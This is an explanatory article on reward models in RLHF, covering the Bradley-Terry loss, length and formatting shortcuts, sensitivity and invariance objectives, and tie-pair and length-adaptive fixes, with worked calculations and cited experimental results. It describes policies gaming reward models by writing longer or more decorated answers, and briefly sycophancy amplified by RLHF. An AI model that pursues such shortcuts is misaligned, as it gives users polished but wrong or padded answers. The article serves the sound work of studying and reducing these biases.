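# Sensitivity and invariance objectives for reward models, and how they counter length and style shortcuts

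## Reward models and the shortcuts they learn

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as an important tool for deploying current machine learning systems. They need reward models because many tasks, such as explaining inflation clearly and correctly, produce answers that no simple program can check. People can usually say which of two explanations is better, so developers train the reward model on many such comparisons, and it can then score answers that nobody has read.

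Good answers tend to be more accurate than bad ones, but they also tend to be longer and more neatly laid out. A reward model can fit the comparisons it is trained on by learning any of these differences, including those unrelated to quality. To counter this, sensitivity objectives train the model to respond to what makes an answer good, while invariance objectives train it to ignore other differences.

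### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, in which a language model writes both answers and a human labeller chooses between them. The reward model often starts as a copy of that language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs one number.

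The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The margin is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the labeller did choose A, the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller chosen B, it would be 1.31. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69, and a margin of 3 in the right direction gives 95% and a loss of 0.05. Training therefore widens the margins of preferred answers, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong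 way round.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on the reasons behind a label, so a margin of 1 that comes from accuracy lowers the loss as much as a margin of 1 that comes from bullet points.

### Three uses of a reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as, partly because the scores are only trustworthy for answers like those in the training pairs. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. The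 policy that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by 2.7. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, although the ranking of the answers stays the same.

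Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Only the ranking of the answers matters, and a larger N means stronger selection.

The remaining use does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula above around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\right]$$

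The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The policy's implicit reward for an answer is higher the more training has raised that answer's probability. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it fits the same kind of pairs with the same kind of loss, so it can learn the same shortcuts.

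### A short right answer and a long wrong one

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly explains in two sentences that plants stop making chlorophyll as daylight decreases, which lets other pigments show. The other opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and attributes the colours to an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, scored the wrong answer slightly higher (−3.0312) than the right one (−3.0468).

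A margin of 0.0156 corresponds to a 50.4% predicted chance that a labeller prefers the hormone answer, which is nearly a coin toss. Best-of-N with these two candidates still returns that answer every time, and it is the wrong one.

Factual accuracy is a causal attribute here because changing it makes the answer better or worse. Length, bold text and the cheerful opening are spurious attributes, which accompany better answers in the training data without making them better. A spurious attribute that a reward model has learned to reward is a shortcut. One could test sensitivity by replacing the pigments with the hormone in the short answer, keeping its length and layout the same, and checking that the score falls as it should. One could test invariance by putting the short answer's key words in bold without adding a fact, which should leave the score unchanged.

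Whether a reward model should be sensitive or invariant to an attribute depends on the prompt. Extra length that adds information is useful if the user wanted detail, so a reward model should not ignore it.

### Length as a reward

People who trained models with RLHF noticed early that answers grew longer, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect more carefully by training reward models and policies, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, on three datasets with different kinds of label. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a prompting trick produces one better and one worse reply.

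| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
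| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the reward gain was not due to length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from the policy writing longer answers, and answers of a given length scored about the same as before. More of the gain on Stack was independent of length, but its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

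One experiment replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on response length, with the highest reward at a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward.

The judges in this experiment were language models simulating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length themselves. But a bias towards length cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters because it discourages padding by repetition, which pushes the policy towards more descriptive text. Still, the experiment shows that these learned rewards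 added little beyond what a word count could supply.

They also tried changing the reinforcement learning step, for example with a stronger KL penalty or a penalty on length. These changes produced shorter answers than standard training, but the answers were still longer than before reinforcement learning. They also balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, with mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average and beat the standard one 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, near chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets. A reward model for harmlessness, by contrast, had a correlation with length of around −0.3, presumably because short refusals are rarely harmful.

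### Bold text, lists and emojis

Length is easy to count, which is one reason it received attention first. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, asked about formatting. They collected answers containing a given pattern, removed the pattern, and kept the rest identical, with 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge that ignores the pattern should pick the decorated version about half the time. These are some of the rates they found, with ties counted as half a win:

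| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (language model as judge) | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| FsfairX (Bradley-Terry reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX, retrained against other biases) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

The emoji column shows that reward models don't always favor decoration. FsfairX penalized emojis, which is as much a failure of invariance as rewarding them. OffsetBias was built to reduce several biases, but formatting was not among them, and it preferred lists more strongly than the model it started from. A win rate records which response scored higher but not by how much, so 95.5% could reflect a large bonus for bold text or a tiny, consistent one.

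Zhang and colleagues then measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a training set, then added back a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the pattern. With no added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding list pairs amounting to 0.14% of the data raised that to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Even with no bold text in its preference data, the model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, and adding bold pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised that to 88%.

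### Evidence from 2026

Reward models have improved since then, but they still rely on this shortcut. Much of the recent evidence comes from RM-Bench, a test set with many cases like the autumn-leaves example. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the richer style on the Hard split.

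In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a widely used preference dataset. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Some of the gap may be warranted, because the short versions of the answers leave out some detail. Even so, the model did worse than chance on Hard, where it had to pick a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one.

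Other models score similarly. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models before applying any fix and found Hard accuracies between 44.6% and 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. They also built a set of human-preference pairs in which style conflicts with the answer people chose. The five models matched the human choice in between 20.3% and 50.7% of these pairs. Random noise in the human votes would pull these figures towards 50%, so it cannot alone explain a score of 20%.

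Large reward models can still rely on shortcuts, and an ordinary benchmark can hide this. Shinoda and colleagues evaluated a 70-billion-parameter model that led the general benchmark RewardBench in December 2025. On RewardBench, it was 96.7% accurate when the preferred answer was longer and 95.7% when it was shorter, so length appeared to have almost no effect. On RM-Bench, however, its accuracy fell from 92.8% on Easy to 52.4% on Hard. FsfairX's bias is visible on both benchmarks, and its RewardBench accuracy was 95.1% when the preferred answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer models penalise length instead.

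### Why a small skew grows

The longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in the data. This modest bias grows when the reward model learns from the data, and again when a policy optimises the reward.

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, WebGPT had the weakest skew towards length but produced the strongest correlation between reward and length, so the size of the skew evidently does not determine the strength of the correlation. When they followed individual pairs through training, the reward models' margins stayed near zero on most of them. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, followed length. Singhal and colleagues think most pairs are hard to learn from, so a minority of easy pairs, which length happens to sort correctly, has an outsized influence. The skew can also enter indirectly, when spurious attributes correlate with causal ones. *Selective Tie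 Learning* (2026) notes that more data of the same kind corrects neither the direct nor the indirect skew.

Even if a reward model accurately learns labellers' mild preference for long answers, optimising against it can greatly amplify that preference. Suppose labellers choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the reward model scores answers on length alone. Its loss is lowest when the predicted preference matches the observed one, which puts the bonus for a longer answer at $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If a policy initially writes long and short answers equally often, optimising it with $\beta = 1$ yields 60% long answers, matching the labels. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, the odds of a long answer become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the share of long answers reaches 98%. Best-of-N with eight samples reaches 99.6%, since it returns a short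 answer only if all eight are short. Real training stops short of the ideal optimum and real scores depend on more than length, but the policy still shifts towards long answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any bounded measure of behaviour, $g$:

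$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

Optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers. A parallel result holds for best-of-N. The bias must already be in the reward, since optimisation does not create it. Strong optimisation depends heavily on the highest-scoring answers, so a reward that favours correct answers on average can still push a policy towards bad ones if a few of them score extremely well.

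The same exponential factor also amplifies real quality, but how far a behaviour shifts depends on how much it varies among the starting model's answers. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, Shapira and colleagues show that the shift scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of those answers that show it. Length and layout vary freely from one sample to the next, while correctness on a hard question often varies little, because a model that does not know the answer gets it wrong nearly every time and leaves few correct answers to select. Zhang and colleagues also note that changing the format is easier than improving the content.

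Their experiments support this. They used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to train policies with ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers, and with online methods, in which the reward model scores new answers from the policy as it trains. Ordinary DPO made bold text and lists more frequent, and the online methods increased them more. One round of online DPO on 20,000 pairs produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds increased it further.

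## Why a reward model needs both sensitivity and invariance

If a reward model's score did not depend on length, a policy would gain nothing by padding its answers. But the same is true of a reward model that gives every answer the same score, and that model is useless for choosing between answers. Trainers therefore have to decide which differences between answers should change the score as well as which should not.

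### Defining the two aims

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined invariance by asking how a model's output would change if one part of its input had been different. Swapping one actor's name for another in a film review, for example, should not change a model's estimate of whether the review is positive. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the definition to reward models. Let $T$ be a prompt with its answer, $Z$ a spurious attribute such as length, and $T(z)$ the prompt and answer as they would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$. The reward $r$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

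$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

The same notation gives a definition of sensitivity. Let $C$ be a causal attribute such as accuracy, and let $c^+$ be a better value of it than $c^-$ for this prompt. The reward is sensitive to $C$ if

$$r(T(c^+)) > r(T(c^-))$$

Suppose a reward model scores an answer using only its quality $q$ and its length $\ell$, with $r = w_q q + w_\ell \ell$. Sensitivity to quality means $w_q > 0$, and invariance to length means $w_\ell = 0$.

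Weights of $(0, 0)$ satisfy the invariance condition. The margin is then zero on every pair, so best-of-N picks an answer at random and reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged. A reward that depends only on the prompt has the same effect. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for the invariant model with the lowest training error.

A reward model with weights of $(1, 0.5)$ on quality and length passes every test of sensitivity to quality, because any improvement at a fixed length raises the score. But it also scores a bad answer higher than one that is one unit better whenever the bad answer is more than two units longer.

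### How much invariance to ask for

Taken literally, invariance to length may rule out every useful reward. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant to $Z$ only if it uses nothing that $Z$ influences. If $Z$ influences every variable, only constant functions are invariant. Length comes close to this because it affects how many facts, examples and caveats an answer contains. A reward invariant to all the consequences of length could not give credit for the extra facts in a longer answer. Trainers usually want only that the score stay the same when an edit changes an answer's length but not its content.

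Such edits are hard to make because, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out, it is very difficult to say what a response of length 100 would have been at length 50. It is easier to check whether scores are statistically independent of length, but independence does not guarantee invariance. For example, a reward could give long answers 1 and short answers 0 on a random half of the prompts, and do the reverse on the other half. Long and short answers would then have the same distribution of scores, yet turning a short answer into a long one would always change its score. Fawkes and Evans show that no set of independence conditions limits how often a change in length changes the score.

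A trainer can teach sensitivity by having a language model rewrite an answer so that one causal attribute gets better or worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which introduces a training procedure called Crome, warns that these rewrites may also change spurious attributes by accident. For instance, adding a missing explanation usually makes an answer longer. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to reward the explanation, the length or both, which is why Crome also uses tie pairs.

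### A reward model with two features

A small calculation makes these effects visible. For each preference pair, let $d = (d_q, d_\ell)$ be the preferred answer's quality and length minus those of the rejected answer. The margin is $m = w \cdot d$, and for small margins the Bradley-Terry loss is approximately

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

Averaging over the pairs gives

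$$L(w) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top \mu + \tfrac{1}{8}\, w^\top M w$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $d$ and $M$ is the average of $d d^\top$, the table of squares and products of the differences. The loss is lowest where its gradient, $-\frac{1}{2}\mu + \frac{1}{4}Mw$, is zero, so

$$w = 2M^{-1}\mu$$

Take

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

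On average, the preferred answer is 1 unit better and 0.6 units longer. The 0.8 means that better answers tend to be longer. The weights on quality and length are $(0.905, 0.238)$, so a unit of length adds 26% as much to the reward as a unit of quality.

This approximation is less accurate for margins as large as those in the example, where the typical (root-mean-square) margin is 1.45. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use the same expansion in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* and put the error in the predicted probability below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Their correction for larger margins multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the ratio of the length weight to the quality weight is more reliable than the size of either weight.

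### Mean bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues studied models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, some causal and some spurious. Most of their analysis concerns DPO, but it covers ordinary reward models as a special case. They proved that training generally gives spurious features some weight through two channels. One is mean bias, where preferred answers have more of the spurious feature on average. The other is leakage, where the spurious feature correlates with a causal one. With two features, their formula reduces to

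$$w_\ell = \underbrace{\frac{2 M_{qq}\,\mu_\ell}{\det M}}_{\text{mean bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{2 M_{q\ell}\,\mu_q}{\det M}}_{\text{leakage}} = 0.714 - 0.476 = 0.238$$

Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight meant for causal features ending up on spurious ones. The minus sign shows that leakage can have the opposite sign from the correlation. Longer answers tend to be better here, so a model that rewards quality already favours them, and the leakage term removes this double counting.

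Leakage can also occur without mean bias. If preferred and rejected answers had the same average length, $\mu_\ell$ would be zero and the length weight would be $-0.476$. The model would penalise length even though the labels show no overall preference for short answers. This may partly explain why balancing a dataset by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, gives mixed results. Balancing brings $\mu_\ell$ close to zero but does not remove the correlation between length and quality.

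### When the labels depend on quality alone

This theorem seems to conflict with a standard result in statistics. Suppose noisy labellers consider only quality, and choose between answers with the probabilities of a Bradley-Terry model whose true weights on quality and length are $(1, 0)$. Given unlimited data in which quality and length are not perfectly correlated, the fitted weights converge to the true ones. Length should therefore get zero weight, even if it correlates strongly with quality.

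The two-feature calculation gives the same result. With labels of this kind, $\mu$ is $(1, 0.4)$, which equals $\frac{1}{2}M$ times the true weights. Preferred answers are still longer on average, but quality explains all the difference. Mean bias and leakage are then 0.476 each and cancel, leaving weights of $(1, 0)$.

The theorem avoids a contradiction because it holds "generically". Moya and colleagues let $\mu$ and $M$ vary independently, so exact cancellation has probability zero. When a Bradley-Terry labeller looks only at quality, $\mu$ depends on $M$ and the cancellation always occurs. The difference therefore lies in the assumption about how the labels arise. In the worked example, $\mu_\ell$ is 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the 0.2 that quality does not explain produces the entire length weight of 0.238.

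Real data can contain such an excess for several reasons, most of which appear in Moya and colleagues' experiments. The simplest is that labellers like length for its own sake, as one of their simulated labellers did with its spurious features. A reward model may also measure quality less accurately than length. In their neural-network experiment, the model received causal features with a noise level of 1.0 and a shortcut feature with a noise level of 0.15. The shortcut was therefore the more accurate measure of the underlying quality, even though the labels came from that quality. This seems likely to happen in real reward models too, since counting words is easier than checking facts.

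Sometimes the data cannot separate a causal feature from a spurious one. Moya and colleagues' small reward-learning example used only three kinds of comparison. The spurious feature changed only when one particular causal feature changed too, so no number of these comparisons can show which of the two mattered.

Training may also stop before the weights settle. With quality-only labels, the first gradient step still points along $\mu = (1, 0.4)$, so length gains weight at the start and loses it later. In the two-feature approximation, gradient descent from zero passes through weights of about $(0.62, 0.15)$ before it reaches $(1, 0)$. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, which had quality-only labels and correlated features, the spurious weights similarly overshot the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps.

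A reward model learns a shortcut from preference training when a spurious attribute still helps to predict the label after the model has accounted for all the quality it can detect. The claim that preference training always produces shortcuts, even with perfect labellers and unlimited data, is therefore too strong.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Where such an excess exists, a larger dataset only makes the estimate of it more precise. Moya and colleagues divide a model's shortfall on new data into two parts. The estimation error comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. The shift error comes from the weights the model would learn from unlimited data, so it doesn't depend on $n$.

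The shift error matters only if the relationship between the spurious feature and preference changes. While longer answers still win as often as in training, a length weight does little harm and may even help prediction. But if better answers become shorter, so that $\mu_\ell$ goes from 0.6 to $-0.6$ while the average quality difference stays at 1, the average margin in the worked example falls from 1.05 to 0.76. A policy trained on the reward can cause such a change by making answers longer without making them better.

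In the neural-network experiment, Moya and colleagues reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality at test time. Accuracy on these reversed pairs was about 25%, far worse than guessing, and it stayed flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

A simulation with a linear model and up to 50,000 pairs gave a similar plateau just below 50%. That result is harder to interpret because the listed settings make the labels depend only on causal features. By the argument above, a model with access to those features should have learned to ignore the spurious ones. The plateau would make sense if the spurious features were correlated with the labels, including their noise, rather than with quality.

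### What ties add

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to change the data and keep the loss function the same. They add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and randomly label one answer in each pair as preferred.

Random labels might seem to teach nothing, but they penalise any confident prediction. If the model gives a tie a margin of $m$, its expected loss is the average of the losses for the two possible labels:

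$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m})\right]$$

The loss on a tied pair, averaged over both possible labels, is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.81 at a margin of 1 and 1.55 at a margin of 3. A margin raises the loss under one label by more than it lowers it under the other, so the average is lowest when the two answers score the same. Training on ties therefore stops changing the spurious weight once it reaches zero. Pairs in which the better answer is always shorter would keep pushing the weight below zero, and too many of them would teach the model to penalize length.

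*Selective Tie Learning* gives the gradient for a tie with spurious difference $d_s$ as

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d_s$$

The two answers in a tied pair have equal causal features, so the gradient has no causal part. The gradient is zero when the model already scores the answers equally, so ties that the model scores unequally are more useful.

In the worked example, suppose the trainer adds one tie for each original pair, and the ties have an average squared length difference of 6. Their random labels cancel in $\mu$, and the ties change only the length entry of $M$, from 2 to 8. The weights become $(0.979, 0.052)$. The length weight is now 5% of the quality weight, down from 26%. The quality weight rises slightly because the model attributes fewer of the wins to length.

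Moya and colleagues derive a general bound for the case where the spurious features all vary equally and independently of one another. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data are ordinary pairs, ties shrink the spurious weights to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. Here $\lambda_0$ is the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity in ties. For the worked example the bound is 25%, and the actual figure is 22%. The bound needs a further assumption about how the ties interact with the original data, which excludes badly designed ties that would strengthen the shortcut.

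Ties can also weaken shortcuts that nobody has identified. If a trainer collects equally good answers that differ in many ways, some will differ in tone, layout or vocabulary, even if nobody measures those differences. Ties don't weaken a shortcut based on a feature that never differs within a tie.

### The experiments with ties

In the neural-network experiment, making ties a quarter of the training data raised accuracy on reversed pairs from about 25% to about 70% and left accuracy on ordinary test pairs unchanged. The improvement appeared only with larger training sets, once estimation error no longer dominated.

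Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, with DPO to choose between two hotels described in text. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other attributes had no effect on quality, but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The training set had 5,000 ordinary pairs, and the tie conditions added enough ties to make up 30% of the enlarged set. The table gives accuracy on three test sets.

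| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with a large spurious contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties whose spurious attributes still follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Both tie conditions used the same amount of data, so the extra examples alone cannot explain the gap between 86.7% and 76.9%. The model trained on high-contrast ties did better with a reversed correlation than with none. This may be because reversed attributes shrink every margin in proportion to the quality difference, while unrelated attributes add noise that can flip a close comparison. In a separate sweep, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% with no ties to 86.4% when half the data were ties. The first 10% of ties produced about half of that gain.

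These results support the mechanism, but the experimental setting differs quite a bit from length and style shortcuts in real reward models. The experimenters invented the spurious attributes and knew exactly which hotels were equally good. They also trained a one-billion-parameter DPO policy rather than a separate reward model. Moya and colleagues call testing on natural preference data an important next step.

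### Ties from an imperfect judge

With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good, but small random mistakes in that judgment do limited damage. Moya and colleagues tested near-ties in a linear simulation where the hidden causal differences had one-fiftieth the variance of the spurious ones, and the method still worked. At that ratio, the weights in the two-feature example are $(0.922, 0.058)$, close to the result for exact ties.

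Larger hidden quality differences between tied responses distort the weights more. If these differences add 1 to the quality entry of $M$, the weights become $(0.644, 0.086)$. The quality weight is a third lower than with exact ties, because training on these pairs makes the model less sensitive to real differences in quality. The length weight is 13% of the quality weight instead of 5%.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are a more serious problem. One commenter on the work objected that trainers cannot observe true quality, only how good an answer looks after a quick check or a careful one. The careful judgement is more accurate, but its errors may strongly resemble those of the quick judgement, and ties chosen by the careful judge will inherit them. The researchers accepted this. They replied that tie training cannot take a model beyond the standard used to pick the ties, but can still reduce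 reliance on whatever misleads the quick check.

The two-feature example supports both the objection and the reply. Suppose a careful judge mistakenly treats one unit of length as worth 0.1 units of quality. This judge would call two answers equal if one was 2 units longer and 0.2 units worse. Adding such ties, again with an average squared length difference of 6, gives weights of $(0.959, 0.126)$ on quality and length. The length weight is now 13% of the quality weight, half the original 26% but still above the judge's own 10%.

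If the judge instead treats a unit of length as worth 0.5 units of quality, the same procedure gives $(0.805, 0.371)$, so a unit of length adds 46% as much reward as a unit of quality. Training on these ties makes the shortcut worse, because the judge relies on length more than the original model did. Tie training pulls the model towards the judge's standard, so it helps only if that standard is less biased than the model.

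### Adding sensitivity pairs

Ties have no effect on $\mu$, so a model can't learn from them that an attribute matters. It has to learn that from ordinary preference pairs or from sensitivity pairs. Suppose the trainer adds one sensitivity pair for each original pair, and each rewrite makes the answer 1 unit better and 1 unit longer. This adds $(1, 1)$ to $\mu$ and 1 to every entry of $M$.

The table gives the quality and length weights for two kinds of original data. In one, the labels track quality, with $\mu = (1, 0.6)$ as before. In the other, labellers barely notice quality, so $\mu = (0.1, 0.6)$.

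| Training data | Labels track quality | Labels barely track quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | (0.905, 0.238) | (−0.167, 0.667) |
| With ties | (0.979, 0.052) | (0.042, 0.146) |
| With sensitivity pairs | (1.083, 0.417) | (0.146, 0.979) |
| With both | (1.273, 0.101) | (0.591, 0.237) |

When the labels track quality, adding only sensitivity pairs raises the weights on both quality and length, and the reward for length rises from 26% to 38% of the reward for quality. The added pairs are all labeled correctly, but they strengthen the shortcut because each improvement also adds length. Adding ties as well lowers the figure to 8%. Ties alone lower it slightly further, to 5%, so best-of-N would gain nothing here from the sensitivity pairs. However, the sensitivity pairs make the quality weight 30% larger, which matters in reinforcement learning because the size of the reward is weighed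 against the KL penalty.

The case for using both sensitivity pairs and ties is stronger when the labels barely track quality. Ties alone then push the model towards a constant reward, with a quality weight of only 0.042, and the remaining variation in reward still favours length. Sensitivity pairs alone produce a model that mostly rewards length. With both, quality has more than twice the weight of length.

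Cleaner rewrites would reduce the need for ties. If each rewrite improved the answer by 1 unit without changing its length, sensitivity pairs alone would give $(1.313, 0.075)$ on the data where labels track quality, so length would add 6% as much to the reward as quality. A rewriter can try to hold length constant because it is easy to measure, but cannot deliberately do the same for a spurious attribute that nobody has noticed.

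## Deciding which attributes should count and measuring what the model relies on

Factual accuracy should clearly change the score, but it is harder to decide whether length should. An answer may be long because it repeats itself, or because the user needs the extra facts or asked for a thousand words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but leaves open whether the ideal correlation between length and preference is zero. People often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

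### What length can stand for

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x) \propto D(z\mid x) + H(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, estimated with an entropy measure. It tends to grow with length. On this account, length has no effect of its own, and extra words help when they carry information and hurt when they make the answer less desirable.

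To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, in several ways and compare the results with its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, lost more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to be comprehensive won 65.8% of comparisons, and concise ones won 16.0%.

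Human raters showed much the same pattern, preferring the comprehensive answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. With GPT-4 as judge, however, the advantage of longer answers shrank above 800 words. Answers of 600 to 800 words beat the ordinary ones 71% of the time, while answers of 800 to 1,000 words did so 67% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and comprehensive answers with ten open reward models. All ten scored the concise answers lowest and the comprehensive answers highest, with averages of 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09 for the three versions. Hu and colleagues interpreted this as length bias, but the human raters ranked the versions the same way, so the ranking alone can't show that the reward models were wrong.

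### The cost of suppressing length on every prompt

If some prompts call for longer answers, a method that removes the effect of length everywhere should do badly on them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on WebGPT. They compared a standard reward model with one trained on length-balanced data and with ODIN, a method that separates length from quality and discards the length part. Their own method, ALBM, keeps the length part but lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

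$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + w(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

During training, a penalty discourages the quality score from correlating with length, and the model learns the weight $w(x)$ from the prompt alone.

| | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when labellers chose the longer answer | Errors when labellers chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
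| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

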